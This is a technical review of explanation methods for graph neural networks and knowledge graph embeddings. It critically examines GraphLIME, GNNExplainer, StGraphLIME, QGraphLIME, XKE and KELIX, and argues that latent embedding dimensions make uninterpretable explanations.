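GraphLIME's weights are never negative, so unlike LIME's coefficients, they don't show the direction of each word's effect. If "neural" is on the list, its presence may have pushed the papers towards the predicted class or away from it. Yamada and colleagues imposed this constraint because a negative weight is hard to interpret. It would mean that nodes with similar values tend to get different outputs.

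GraphLIME also doesn't give a formula for the prediction. Its surrogate approximates a matrix of similarities between nodes, so we cannot enter an altered paper and get back a probability. To measure its fidelity, we therefore have to fit a second model to the selected features.

The choice between duplicate features is arbitrary. If "neural" and "network" occur in exactly the same papers, their matrices are identical and only the sum of their weights affects the objective. A weight of 0.55 on either word, or any split between them, fits equally well. Duplicates are common in small neighbourhoods. With five papers, a word can be present in some and absent from others in 30 ways, but swapping presence and absence leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, so only 15 are distinguishable. However many of Cora's 1,433 words vary among those papers, they fall into at most 15 groups, and GraphLIME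 cannot distinguish words in the same group. In larger neighbourhoods, rare words that each occur in only one paper are still duplicates if it is the same paper.

Unlike LIME, GraphLIME gives every node in the neighbourhood the same weight, including the target. Its list of selected features can therefore include a word that the target paper does not contain. Huang and colleagues mention a variant that keeps only the similarities between directly linked nodes, but they used all pairs.

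Data from Agarwal and colleagues fit this. They flipped one sensitive feature of the target node (gender, race or age, depending on the dataset) and compared the explanations before and after. GraphLIME's explanations changed by only 0.06 to 0.07, while random selections of features differed by 0.39 to 0.42. A small change is correct if the GNN's prediction also barely changed, but we would also expect a small change from a method in which the target is one node among many.

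Finally, the list contains only features. It does not show which neighbours or citations affected the prediction, and Huang and colleagues left this for future work. They also assume that a person can understand each feature.

### Tests with simulated users

Huang and colleagues ran three experiments on Cora and PubMed. They explained two types of GNN: GraphSAGE, which combines each node's vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors, and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The "users" in the experiments were fixed rules for deciding what a person would conclude from an explanation, and no people took part.

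Besides LIME, the main comparison was with GNNExplainer. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, in *GNNExplainer* (2019), look for a small subgraph G_S and a subset of features X_S that maximise

H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is fixed for a trained GNN, so this means finding the part of the graph that leaves the GNN most certain of its prediction. There are too many subgraphs to check, so GNNExplainer learns a number between 0 and 1 for each edge by gradient descent, and a similar mask for the features. To hide a feature, it substitutes values drawn from other nodes, because setting it to zero would have no effect on features that are already near zero.

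Ying and colleagues built GNNExplainer mainly to find structure. On four artificial datasets with planted shapes, such as a five-node "house", it identified the right edges with an accuracy of 0.836 to 0.948. They supported the feature mask with two illustrated examples. Huang and colleagues' experiments compare only features, so they test the part of GNNExplainer with the least supporting evidence.

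#### Finding noise features

In the first experiment, Huang and colleagues added 10 random features to every node, trained GNNs to a test accuracy above 80%, and explained their predictions for 200 test nodes. A GNN that accurate should mostly ignore the random features, so a good explanation should select few of them. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer selected almost none. LIME usually selected between one and four, as did a baseline that chose features at random.

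The result for the random baseline is strange. Including the noise features, Cora has 1,443 features, so ten random picks would include a noise feature only about 7% of the time. It would take about 144 picks to include one on average. Either the explanations in this test were much longer than ten features, or the baseline did not choose uniformly.

The test also cannot distinguish an explainer that correctly reports that the GNN ignores noise from one that would never report noise at all.

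#### Deciding whether to trust a prediction

For the second experiment, Huang and colleagues marked 30% of the features at random as untrustworthy. They then removed these features from the test nodes, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if this changed it. The simulated users had to reach the same verdicts from the explanations alone. These are their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on the trustworthy predictions, for explanations of ten features:

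| Method | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, GAT | PubMed, GraphSAGE | PubMed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 95.3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIME | 89.3 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 77.6 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 70.8 |
| Greedy removal | 71.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Random features | 40.4 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 36.2 |

Greedy removal deletes the features that contribute most until the prediction changes. GraphLIME kept its lead with explanations of 15, 20 and 25 features.

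The evaluation used different rules for different methods. For GraphLIME and LIME, the user fitted a separate linear model, removed the untrustworthy features in the explanation, and distrusted the prediction only if the linear model's answer changed. For the other three methods, the user distrusted the prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy feature, however minor. Ten features chosen at random would all be trustworthy only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10), so under the second rule the user distrusts nearly every prediction unless the explainer avoids untrustworthy features. The large gap between GraphLIME and GNNExplainer therefore doesn't come from a fair comparison.

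The published scores do not fit the second rule either. A user who accepts 2.8% of predictions at random can reach an F1 of at most about 5.5%, far below the 40.4% in the table. The experiment probably applied the rule differently than the paper describes.

The comparison between LIME and GraphLIME is fairer because both used the same rule. GraphLIME led LIME by 6.0 and 4.8 points on Cora and by 8.9 and 13.0 points on PubMed.

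#### Choosing the better classifier

In the third and most demanding experiment, Huang and colleagues again added 10 noise features and trained pairs of GNNs whose test accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. An algorithm selected 5 to 30 nodes so that their explanations covered as many important features as possible. The simulated user looked at these explanations and chose the GNN whose explanations contained fewer noise features.

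Over 200 rounds, GraphLIME identified the more accurate GNN more often than LIME and GNNExplainer did, and its success rate rose as the user saw more nodes. The other two were only slightly better than guessing. GNNExplainer had avoided noise very well in the first experiment, but in this third experiment an explainer has to reveal noise when a GNN relies on it. GraphLIME's success here is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than its success in the first experiment.

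#### An independent test

Agarwal and colleagues included GraphLIME in their test of unfaithfulness, in which the target keeps only the selected quarter of its features. The most direct baseline is a random quarter. Lower scores are better:

| Method | German credit | Recidivism | Credit defaulter | Cora | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 0.158 | 0.191 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.260 |
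| Random features | 0.208 | 0.312 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.529 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.430 |

GraphLIME beat random features on all five, but GNNExplainer did much better on the first three. The scores on Cora are too small to separate the methods. This test removes words only from the target paper and leaves its neighbours' words in place, so even a random selection hardly changes the output. GraphLIME's clearest success was on ogbn-arxiv, where it had the lowest score of all nine methods and baselines. Each paper's 128 features in that dataset are coordinates of averaged word vectors, so the selected features would mean nothing to a reader.

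### Whether nonlinearity explains the gain

Huang and colleagues attribute GraphLIME's advantage partly to its nonlinear surrogate. They support this with a drawing of a curved decision boundary that a straight line fits badly. Their experiments do not test the claim, because LIME and GraphLIME differed in their samples as well as their surrogates. LIME fitted a linear lasso to altered versions of the target node's features, while GraphLIME fitted HSIC Lasso to real neighbours. Huang and colleagues did not fit a linear lasso to the same neighbours, which would have separated the two effects. KGEPrisma, a method for knowledge graph embeddings, does compare linear and nonlinear surrogates on the same cases.

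On Cora, the features leave almost no room for nonlinearity. A word is either absent (0) or present (1), and a straight line can pass through any two points, so every function of a single word is linear. The Gaussian similarity between two papers is 1 if they agree on the word and some constant c if they disagree, which we can write as

1 − (1 − c)(x_i − x_j)²

If we expand the square, centring removes every term that depends on only one of the two papers. This leaves a constant multiple of x_i x_j, the similarity that a linear method uses, and normalising removes the constant. GraphLIME's feature matrices on Cora are therefore identical to those of a linear version.

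Only the output matrix can add nonlinearity, and it may add very little. Two probabilities differ by at most 1. With a kernel width of 1, a difference of 0.5 gives a Gaussian similarity of 0.883, and the linear approximation 1 − d²/2 gives 0.875. A word's relevance score is then close to its squared correlation with the GNN's predicted probability. A narrower kernel would be more nonlinear. The output matrix could also compare the probabilities of all seven classes at once, which would give GraphLIME more information than LIME gets from a single class, but this advantage would not come from nonlinearity.

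PubMed is better than Cora for testing nonlinear effects because its features are word frequencies weighted by how rare each word is. GraphLIME's lead over LIME was larger on PubMed, as we would expect if Huang and colleagues' explanation is right. But PubMed has more papers, fewer classes and a smaller vocabulary than Cora, and any of these differences could have changed the gap. On both datasets, the difference in sampling is at least as plausible an explanation for GraphLIME's lead, since LIME never varies the words of linked papers.

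### From features to nodes and subgraphs

Toyokuni and Yamada (2023), in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, adapted the method to find important nodes and edges. Their version, StGraphLIME, explains the classification of a whole graph and does not use real neighbours. In most experiments, it makes 200 altered copies of the graph, for instance by removing a few random nodes from each, and runs the GNN on every copy. It then builds a similarity matrix for each node, showing which pairs of copies match in either containing or lacking that node, and applies HSIC Lasso as before.

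They tried three penalties. The first is the usual lasso penalty, which selects nodes one by one. The second applies to groups of nodes, such as the nodes on a random walk or the functional parts of a molecule, so that a group tends to enter or leave the explanation together. The third, called the fused penalty, adds a cost for giving different weights to linked nodes:

λ Σ_v α_v + μ Σ_(u,v) |α_u − α_v|

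Here α_v is the weight of node v, and the second sum runs over the edges. This favours connected clusters without needing predefined groups.

Most tests used artificial graphs with known answers. In one, the GNN had to distinguish a cycle from a wheel, which is a cycle with a hub in the middle. In another, each graph had two parts, and the explanation had to find both hubs. SubgraphX, one of the comparison methods, searches for a connected subgraph that contributes strongly to the prediction.

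| Task | StGraphLIME | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ranked first | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Both hubs in the top two | 0.75–0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bridge between two cycles in the top two | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Share of top four nodes in the correct pattern | 0.98–1.00 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

The two-hub task shows the benefit of removing several nodes at once. Graphs with one hub and graphs with two belonged to the same class, so removing one hub from a two-hub graph should not change its class. StGraphLIME removed four nodes from each copy, so with a 20-node graph, both hubs would be missing from about 3% of the copies, or six out of 200. SubgraphX failed at this task because it always returns a connected subgraph, and the hubs were not next to each other.

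GNNExplainer's score on the first task is partly an artefact of how Toyokuni and Yamada converted its edge scores to node scores. They gave each node the highest score of any edge attached to it, so the two nodes joined by the best edge always tie, and the hub could never come first outright. GNNExplainer also used a fixed learning rate, whereas they tuned StGraphLIME's penalties on validation graphs with known answers, which someone explaining a real prediction would not have.

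On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the correct explanations are unknown, so Toyokuni and Yamada measured how far the prediction fell when they blanked out the features of the selected atoms. They kept the molecules' structure intact to stay closer to the training data. StGraphLIME beat GNNExplainer, but SubgraphX was best. On short sequences of graphs, 77% to 80% of StGraphLIME's top-ranked nodes were correct, compared with 61% for a method that blanks out one node at a time.

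The number of altered copies needed limits the method on large graphs. Covering every combination of n nodes takes 2^n copies, which is about a million for 20 nodes. With far fewer copies, a node can appear important because it happened to be missing from the same copies as another node. Toyokuni and Yamada warn that larger graphs therefore lead to more false positives.

StGraphLIME does not show whether a nonlinear surrogate improves on a linear one either. The presence of a node is a binary feature, like a word in Cora, so its similarity matrix is again equivalent to a linear one. Toyokuni and Yamada did not compare HSIC Lasso with a linear surrogate.

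Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGraphLIME*, did make this comparison, on quantum GNNs. These networks do part of their calculation in a quantum circuit, whose measurements are random, so the same graph can produce different outputs. QGraphLIME fits many surrogates to repeated measurements and reports how often each node ranks near the top and how much its score varies. To estimate the distribution of a result to within ε everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

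m ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

independent surrogates. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185.

Jena and colleagues limited the graphs in the wheel and two-hub tasks to 16 nodes because they simulated the circuits on an ordinary computer and needed one qubit per node. QGraphLIME always ranked the single hub first, and it put both hubs in the top two in 90% of cases. StGraphLIME, which measures each copy only once, did so in 30% to 40% of cases.

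When logistic regression, a linear surrogate, replaced HSIC Lasso, accuracy on the single hub was 0.90 instead of 1.00. On two hubs, logistic regression always had both in the top six, as did HSIC Lasso with the usual penalty, while the group version scored 0.90. All the accuracies in the paper are multiples of 0.1, which suggests that each comes from about ten graphs, so these differences may amount to a single graph.

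Jena and colleagues conclude that nonlinear surrogates are more reliable, and say that the linear one agreed less well with the network's predictions when only the selected nodes remained. But in their table, the linear surrogate, logistic regression, agreed better. It scored 0.924 on graphs with one hub, against 0.844 and 0.866 for the two HSIC versions, and 0.900 on graphs with two hubs, against 0.863 and 0.873. These scores are uncertain because the columns for keeping and removing the selected nodes appear to swap places between tables. The linear surrogate's explanations of the two-hub graphs were less concise, with substantial weight on every node. However, HSIC Lasso's penalty pushes weights to zero, so its shorter explanations may come from the penalty rather than the nonlinear kernel.

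## Why a list of embedding dimensions tells a person nothing

LIME explains a text classifier with statements such as "Word XYZ is significant for the prediction". Applied directly to a knowledge graph embedding, it produces "Dimension 123 is significant for the prediction". People can understand the first statement but not the second. Polleti and Cozman (2019) drew this contrast in *Faithfully Explaining Predictions of Knowledge Embeddings* to argue that latent dimensions make bad explanations.

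Readers need feature names because they judge an explanation against what they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader can see that this word has nothing to do with religion, so the classifier will probably fail on other texts. A list of column numbers would have been just as accurate, but readers could not have used it to find the problem.

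GraphLIME's surrogate works directly on the features, so its explanations depend on readers understanding them. Huang and colleagues assume that each feature comes from the real world and that humans can understand it, but the algorithm doesn't check this. HSIC Lasso compares columns of numbers, so it will also rank latent dimensions, as it did when Agarwal and colleagues ran GraphLIME on ogbn-arxiv.

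### Labelled features, lost labels and latent dimensions

The features in the German credit dataset have labels such as gender and age. If an explanation of a rejected loan lists "age", the applicant can ask whether age should matter.

Each of Cora's 1,433 features records whether a paper contains a certain word, but the standard release doesn't say which word. A Haskell library on Hackage, a public code archive, reproduces the release notes, which describe only two files. One gives each paper's ID, its 1,433 zeros and ones, and its class. The other lists the citations. Grimal (2012) repackaged the dataset with extra files that name the classes and map the rows to the papers' original IDs, but no file names the words. The HGX Team distributes a version that groups papers by author. It gives the authors' names in plain text but lists a paper's words as numbers, such as "118, 125, 176".

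On standard Cora, GraphLIME returns column numbers, and someone has to find the vocabulary to translate them into words such as "neural" and "Bayesian". The simulated users in Huang and colleagues' experiments didn't need the words, because their rules only checked whether a column was on a list of untrustworthy or random columns.

The labels can be recovered with some work. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) traced Cora's papers to an older collection that has their titles and abstracts as plain text. Of the 2,708 papers, 474 had wrong titles, and the researchers searched for these by hand. They couldn't trace nine papers, and 32 entries were copies of just 13 papers. With the recovered text, one could match each column to the word that occurs in the same papers. The labels would be stems such as "reinforc", because whoever built the vocabulary cut off word endings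 first.

*TAGLAS* (2024), a collection of graph datasets with text, uses a newer version of Cora with titles and abstracts, but the papers in it are hard to match to those in the old version. *Text-space Graph Foundation Models* (2024) also had to extract the text again for Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer, another citation network. Chang's R package *Collapsed Gibbs Sampling Methods for Topic Models* (2015) includes a vocabulary, but for a different selection of 2,410 Cora papers. The labels therefore happen to be missing because of how people packaged the data.

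The words would have exposed a fault in the Cora dataset. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* found that 42.3% of the papers, and 61.8% of those on reinforcement learning, contain the name of their own class in the title or abstract, and the vocabulary doesn't exclude these words. A reader who saw "reinforc" and "learn" at the top of an explanation might realise that the GNN could get the class directly from the paper's text, but couldn't tell this from two column numbers.

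To reduce this leak, the researchers replaced the words with 302 new features. Only two of these, which measure the length of the title, mean anything to a reader. The other 300 are coordinates of averaged word vectors, latent dimensions that never had labels, unlike the word features, whose labels had been lost.

TransE starts training from random numbers, and nobody assigns a property to any of its latent dimensions. In *Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Feng and Hu define an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept to a domain that people can understand, such as words or pixels. A vocabulary file would provide this mapping for Cora, but no such file exists for TransE's dimensions. Someone would have to discover what dimension 123 tracks, if it tracks anything.

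### Why the axes can be arbitrary

In some models, the coordinates could have been completely different without changing a single prediction. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves this for models that take a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates. Let u be the embedding of a category, w the weights, and Q an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. If we apply the same change to the embedding and the weights, then

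(Qᵀw)ᵀ(Qᵀu) = wᵀQQᵀu = wᵀu

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Papageorgiou concludes that people should interpret the model's predictive performance and structural relationships, and not the values of particular coordinates.

TransE has the same freedom if it uses Euclidean distance. Rotating all the entity and relation vectors together gives

‖Qh + Qr − Qt‖ = ‖Q(h + r − t)‖ = ‖h + r − t‖

Every triple keeps its score, and every ranking stays the same. For example, we can rotate the family in which Ben sits at (1, 2) and "father of" is the step (0, −1). Suppose also that a linear surrogate for some prediction about Ben has the weights (1, 0), so that only dimension 1 matters:

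| Rotation | Ben | "father of" | Clara | Surrogate's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (0, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 45° | (−0.71, 2.12) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 90° | (−2, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In each row, Ben's vector plus "father of" gives Clara's vector, and the surrogate's output for Ben is 1. But the explanation changes from "dimension 1 matters" to "both dimensions matter equally" and then to "dimension 2 matters".

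In a space with many dimensions, rotation can also change the length of the explanation. With 200 dimensions, it can turn a weight of 1 on one dimension into a weight of about 0.07 (1/√200) on every dimension. The sum of the absolute weights, which the lasso penalises, then rises from 1 to about 14. LIME could explain the original model with one dimension, but any short explanation of the rotated model would omit most of the dimensions that matter, even though the two models make identical predictions.

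This argument doesn't apply to every version of TransE. Bordes and colleagues also allow a distance that adds up absolute differences, and rotation changes that distance. The step (0, −1) has length 1 by this measure, but length 1.41 after a 45° rotation. Only reordering the axes or flipping their signs preserves all such distances. The training algorithm can also make some orientations more likely than others. Polleti and Cozman trained TransE with Adagrad, which adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate and so depends on where the axes are. But even when training makes an orientation more likely, it doesn't name the axes.

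DistMult's axes are less arbitrary, because it multiplies matching coordinates and a rotation would usually mix them. *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) explains that DistMult is a constrained form of the canonical decomposition, which writes a table of scores as a sum of products, one per coordinate. *Analysis and Approximation of the Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decomposition* (2011) calls such a decomposition unique if the only alternatives come from reordering the coordinates or rescaling them so that the changes cancel out. In DistMult, for instance, doubling coordinate 17 of every entity and dividing coordinate 17 of every relation by four leaves every score the same.

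DistMult isn't always unique in this sense. If two coordinates have the same value r in every relation vector, their joint contribution is

r(h₁t₁ + h₂t₂)

and we can rotate the entities in those two dimensions without changing any score.

Rescaling alone can also change LIME's explanation. If every entity's coordinate 17 is doubled and every relation's is divided by four, the contribution to the score, h₁₇r₁₇t₁₇, stays the same, because 2 × ¼ × 2 = 1. But a surrogate fitted to small changes in h estimates r₁₇t₁₇, which halves. If dimensions 17 and 40 had coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, dimension 17 would fall to 0.3 and rank below dimension 40. A penalty on large vectors during training can fix the scale, but the ranking would then depend on the choice of penalty.

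ComplEx has some rotational freedom within each coordinate. If we multiply coordinate k of every entity by e^(iθ), which turns it through the angle θ in the complex plane, then

(h_k e^(iθ)) · r_k · (t̄_k e^(−iθ)) = h_k r_k t̄_k

Earlier, Ben was 1 and both Clara and "father of" were i, which gave (Ben, father of, Clara) a score of 1. Rotating both people's values by 90° makes Ben i and Clara −1, and the score is still Re(i · i · (−1)) = 1. Ben's value has moved from the real part to the imaginary part, although its magnitude is the same, so an explanation that treats the two parts as separate features is arbitrary.

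*Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* (2017) gives another example, in which the entity vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. Adding the same imaginary number to every coordinate of a relation then changes no score. The paper notes that this freedom doesn't imply poor predictions on new facts, so a model can predict well even when its coordinates are partly arbitrary. Even where the axes are fixed, they have no labels to tell a person what they represent.

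### The missing path from facts to vectors

LIME can use features that the opaque model doesn't take as input, as long as it can convert them back into that input. It does this for a classifier that takes averaged word vectors.

A knowledge graph embedding has no such conversion. The model scores (Anna, grandmother of, Clara) by looking up three vectors in a table, and deleting (Ben, father of, Clara) from the graph does not change the table.

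Whether the numbers have labels and whether there is a path back to the input are separate problems:

| Model and input | Do the numbers have labels? | Can we alter a readable part and run the model again? |
|---|---|---|
| GNN on German credit | Yes | Yes |
| GNN on standard Cora | No, but they are recoverable | Yes for citations; for words, only after recovering the labels |
| Text classifier on averaged word vectors | No | Yes, by deleting words |
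| Knowledge graph embedding | No | No, unless we retrain it or approximate the effect |

Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2024), who introduced KGEPrisma in *From Latent to Lucid*, say that methods such as LIME and SHAP are hard to apply to link prediction. These methods score parts of the input, which in this case consists of latent vectors, and scoring the vectors' coordinates gives "minimal insight" into why the model made a prediction. The researchers also object to methods that retrain the model on data with some facts removed, because these are too slow for large graphs.

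If training takes ten minutes, retraining on 5,000 altered graphs, the number of samples Ribeiro and colleagues used, would take almost 35 days for one explanation. Training is also usually random, so two runs on the same graph give different scores. Each altered graph may need several runs to separate the effect of the missing facts from chance.

Deleting a fact and retraining shows what another model would have learned without that fact. This helps identify which training data mattered, but it is less direct evidence of how the existing model computes its score than deleting a word, which shows how that same model responds to a new input.

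A faster approximation keeps most of the vectors fixed and refits only those of the entities in the deleted fact. This can miss facts that support each other. In the family example, both children have the vector (1, 1), and the vector for "sibling of" is almost zero. If we delete (Ben, father of, Clara) and refit only Clara's vector, it returns to (1, 1) because of her remaining fact, (Clara, sibling of, David). No score changes, so the deleted fact seems irrelevant, although a person would cite it to show that Anna is Clara's grandmother. Deleting both facts together would reveal their effect, but testing combinations requires many more refits.

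Polleti and Cozman alter the entity's vector and then use the embedding itself to infer facts about the altered entity. This avoids the missing map from facts to vectors and requires only a map from vectors to facts, which is much easier to build. As with other methods that add noise to vectors, we cannot say what an altered vector stands for. Liu and colleagues mention this objection to explaining language models by altering word vectors.

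### Replies to the argument

One reply is that experts can use dimension scores even if the public can't. Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation's interpretability depends on the audience, and Polleti and Cozman accept that machine learning practitioners may be comfortable with vector dimensions. Liu and colleagues distinguish developers, who want to find a model's defects, from end users, who want help with a decision. A developer could use dimension scores to find coordinates that affect no predictions, or to see whether two relations depend on the same coordinates.

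Polleti and Cozman discuss ITransF, a model that learns which latent concepts relations share. It can show a strong link between "nominated for" and "honored for", but they point out that it is still hard to tell what the shared concept is. We might guess that it has to do with high-quality work, but only because we can read the names of the relations, since the coordinates don't help.

Dimension scores can help developers debug a saved model, because its axes stay fixed and the scores can be compared across predictions. Comparing them with the scores of a retrained TransE model makes little sense, because the new model's axes may point in different directions. Developers can also often use measures that don't depend on the axes. For example, to find out whether 200 dimensions are too many, they can compute the singular values of the table of entity vectors, which show how much the vectors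 vary along each independent direction and don't change under rotation.

However, some dimensions do track recognisable properties. *Explaining Node Embeddings* reports that measures such as a node's number of links can explain the dimensions of node embeddings, and *DINE* (2023) relates dimensions to communities of nodes. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) used independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions, and found interpretable axes in word embeddings.

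These results show that embeddings contain properties people can recognise, but a property needn't match one of the original coordinates. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives the example of positive words, which may have similar vectors although no single coordinate is likely to represent positive sentiment. Researchers can rotate the space until an axis matches such a property, and *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that this loses no information. Because TransE's axes are arbitrary, people can also replace them with better ones.

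Rotation can't make every axis more readable, at least by one measure. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) scores the interpretability of coordinate k as

Σ_i Σ_j W_ik W_jk (W_i · W_j)

where W_i is the vector of word i, scaled to length 1, and W_ik is its value on coordinate k. The score is high if similar words have similar values on that coordinate. Adding up the scores of all the coordinates gives

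Σ_i Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

which rotation doesn't change, because it preserves every product W_i · W_j. If one coordinate's score rises, the others must fall in total. The measure doesn't test whether a person could name what the words have in common, so it is only a rough guide to readability. Still, it suggests that an explainer could easily select dimensions that nobody can name, because the dimensions that matter most for a prediction needn't be the readable ones.

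This reply does show that a latent dimension can become informative, but only after someone finds out what it tracks and checks that the name they give it fits. Readers would then learn from the name, not from the number 123.

LIME never required the surrogate to use the model's own features. Ribeiro and colleagues, who proposed it, ask for a representation that people can understand "regardless of the actual features used by the model". Polleti and Cozman say that LIME assumes the features are interpretable, which is wrong about the original method. Their criticism does apply to running LIME on an embedding as if its coordinates were columns in an ordinary table, and to GraphLIME, whose surrogate always uses the same features as the GNN.

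This reply is correct, and Polleti and Cozman themselves conclude that explanations of embeddings need different features from those the model uses. LIME's definition allows a surrogate whose features are facts such as (Ben, father of, Clara), but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how Clara's vector would change without that fact.

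## Surrogates built on facts, paths and rules

We can easily find which facts a changed vector implies, even though it is hard to calculate how a missing fact would change the vector. Suppose we move Ben from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9). To complete (Ben, father of, ?), TransE adds the step (0, −1), arrives at (1.1, 0.9) and returns the nearest entities, which are still Clara and David at (1, 1). So we can describe the altered Ben by the facts the embedding predicts for him.

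Several surrogate methods for knowledge graph embeddings take samples near a vector, where cases are easy to alter, but fit the simple model to facts, paths or rules. An explanation can then refer to a person's profession instead of dimension 123 of the vector.

A readable feature can correlate closely with a prediction without affecting it. When TransE scores a person's religion, it uses only the vectors for the person, the relation "religion" and the candidate answer. A known fact about the person's profession affects the score only through its influence on those vectors during training. A surrogate fitted to a trained embedding shows which facts correlate with the score, but finding out which facts the vectors depend on requires changing the training data.

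### XKE: one surrogate for the whole embedding

An early method, XKE, imitates the embedding as a whole instead of explaining one prediction at a time. In *Interpreting Embedding Models of Knowledge Bases*, Gusmão, Correia and colleagues (2018) applied it to TransE, which they used to classify triples as true or false. For each triple, XKE uses random walks through the graph to look for chains of relations that connect the head to the tail. Each type of chain is a yes-or-no feature, and XKE trains a logistic regression for each relation to reproduce TransE's classifications from these features. Each weighted chain can be read as a Horn rule, an if-then statement with a single conclusion.

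For example, TransE classified as true the statement that Francis II of the Two Sicilies was Roman Catholic. XKE found three chains supporting this. One goes through his parents, who had the same religion (weight 2.456), and two go through his spouse, who also had it and whom the graph links to him in both directions (1.946 and 1.913). These weights and the constant term of 1.017 add up to 7.332, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.9993.

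This explanation is sensible and easy to read, but for many triples XKE could not produce one like it. On FB13, an extract of Freebase with 75,043 entities and 13 relations, it found no chain for 45% of the test triples, which left only the constant term as an explanation. XKE agreed with TransE on 73.3% of all test triples and on 80.5% of those with at least one chain, which implies about 64% agreement on the rest.

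On a second dataset, NELL186, overall agreement was higher, at 86.6%. But the same calculation gives about 86% for triples with no chain, so the rules added almost nothing to the fidelity score. The logistic regression was also more accurate than TransE on this dataset (89.1% against 86.4%). Gusmão and colleagues sensibly conclude that in such cases people should use the readable model for the predictions too, and train it on the real labels.

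Gusmão and colleagues also tried taking the chains from a graph of facts predicted by TransE. This version explained why Hypatia of Alexandria was a scientist with the rule that whatever caused her death was also a scientist. The rule had a large weight, 3.746, and the surrogate agreed with TransE's prediction. The rule exposes a defect in TransE, which had assigned professions to causes of death, but it doesn't show that TransE used Hypatia's cause of death to predict her profession. Gusmão and colleagues say that this version captures correlations between the model's predictions.

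Members of the same group have continued with rules. In *Explaining answers generated by knowledge graph embeddings*, Ruschel, Gusmao and Cozman (2024) build rules from paths in the input graph, using contextual and heuristic cues in the search.

### KELIX: describing noisy copies of an entity

Polleti and Cozman wanted higher fidelity than XKE's, so they fitted a separate surrogate around each prediction. Later work calls their method KELIX. To explain why an embedding gives a person a certain religion, it takes five steps:

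1. Add random noise to the person's vector to make 5,000 altered copies.
2. For each copy, use the embedding to predict a nationality, a profession, an ethnicity and so on. The top answer for each relation is a readable feature.
3. Record whether the embedding's top answer for the copy's religion is the one to explain.
4. Give more weight to copies closer to the original vector.
5. Fit a sparse logistic regression to the features, and report those with the largest positive and negative coefficients.

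KELIX can also use longer paths, such as the gender of the person's spouse, by feeding the answer to one query into the next. Polleti and Cozman's test used only single relations. They trained TransE with 100 dimensions on FB13 and published explanations for three predictions, all about Jesus:

| Prediction | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Religion: Judaism | ethnicity Jew (1.03), profession rabbi (0.82), nationality Israel (0.73) | nationality Puerto Rico (0.92), cause of death crucifixion (0.40), profession prophet (0.27) |
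| Religion: Christian | cause of death crucifixion (1.03), nationality Puerto Rico (0.75), cause of death air crash (0.50) | nationality Israel (1.05), place of birth Lahore (0.97), ethnicity Jew (0.75) |
| Cause of death: crucifixion | religion Christian (0.57), profession prophet (0.50), place of birth Cluj-Napoca (0.41) | religion Judaism (1.22), place of birth Kabul (0.91), ethnicity Javanese (0.77) |

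Polleti and Cozman inspected these reasons themselves and judged the method successful because each prediction had at least one reason that made sense. They didn't measure how well the surrogates matched TransE, although the paper's title describes the explanations as faithful. They left tests with human subjects for later.

The embedding was also a poor source of facts. KELIX builds its features from the embedding's first-ranked answers, but the embedding ranked the correct entity first for only about 23% of test triples.

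#### Where Puerto Rico comes from

The reasons in the table describe the noisy copies, not Jesus himself. The Puerto Rico coefficient means that copies predicted to be Puerto Rican were also more likely to be predicted to be Christian. This can happen because of the geometry of TransE.

Let u be the point that TransE reaches by adding the relation's vector to the original head vector, and let ε be the noise. If the model uses Euclidean distance, it prefers answer a to answer b when

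2ε · (a − b) > ‖u − a‖² − ‖u − b‖²

Only the left side depends on the noise. The predicted religion changes from Judaism to Christian if the noise points far enough along the difference between the vectors for those two answers, and the predicted nationality changes from Israel to Puerto Rico if the same noise points far enough along the difference between the vectors for those two countries. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the correlation between the two left sides is the cosine of the angle between the differences. The coefficient therefore reflects how the answers' vectors are positioned relative to each other, and nationality plays no part in the religion score.

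Training can produce such an alignment from real patterns in the graph. Suppose many people in the graph are Israeli and Jewish, and many others are Puerto Rican and Christian. Fitting both groups pulls Judaism − Israel and Christian − Puerto Rico towards the same vector, the difference between the two relations, so Christian − Judaism and Puerto Rico − Israel become parallel. "Puerto Rico" may therefore reflect a true regularity about other people, even though it is absurd as a reason for anything about Jesus.

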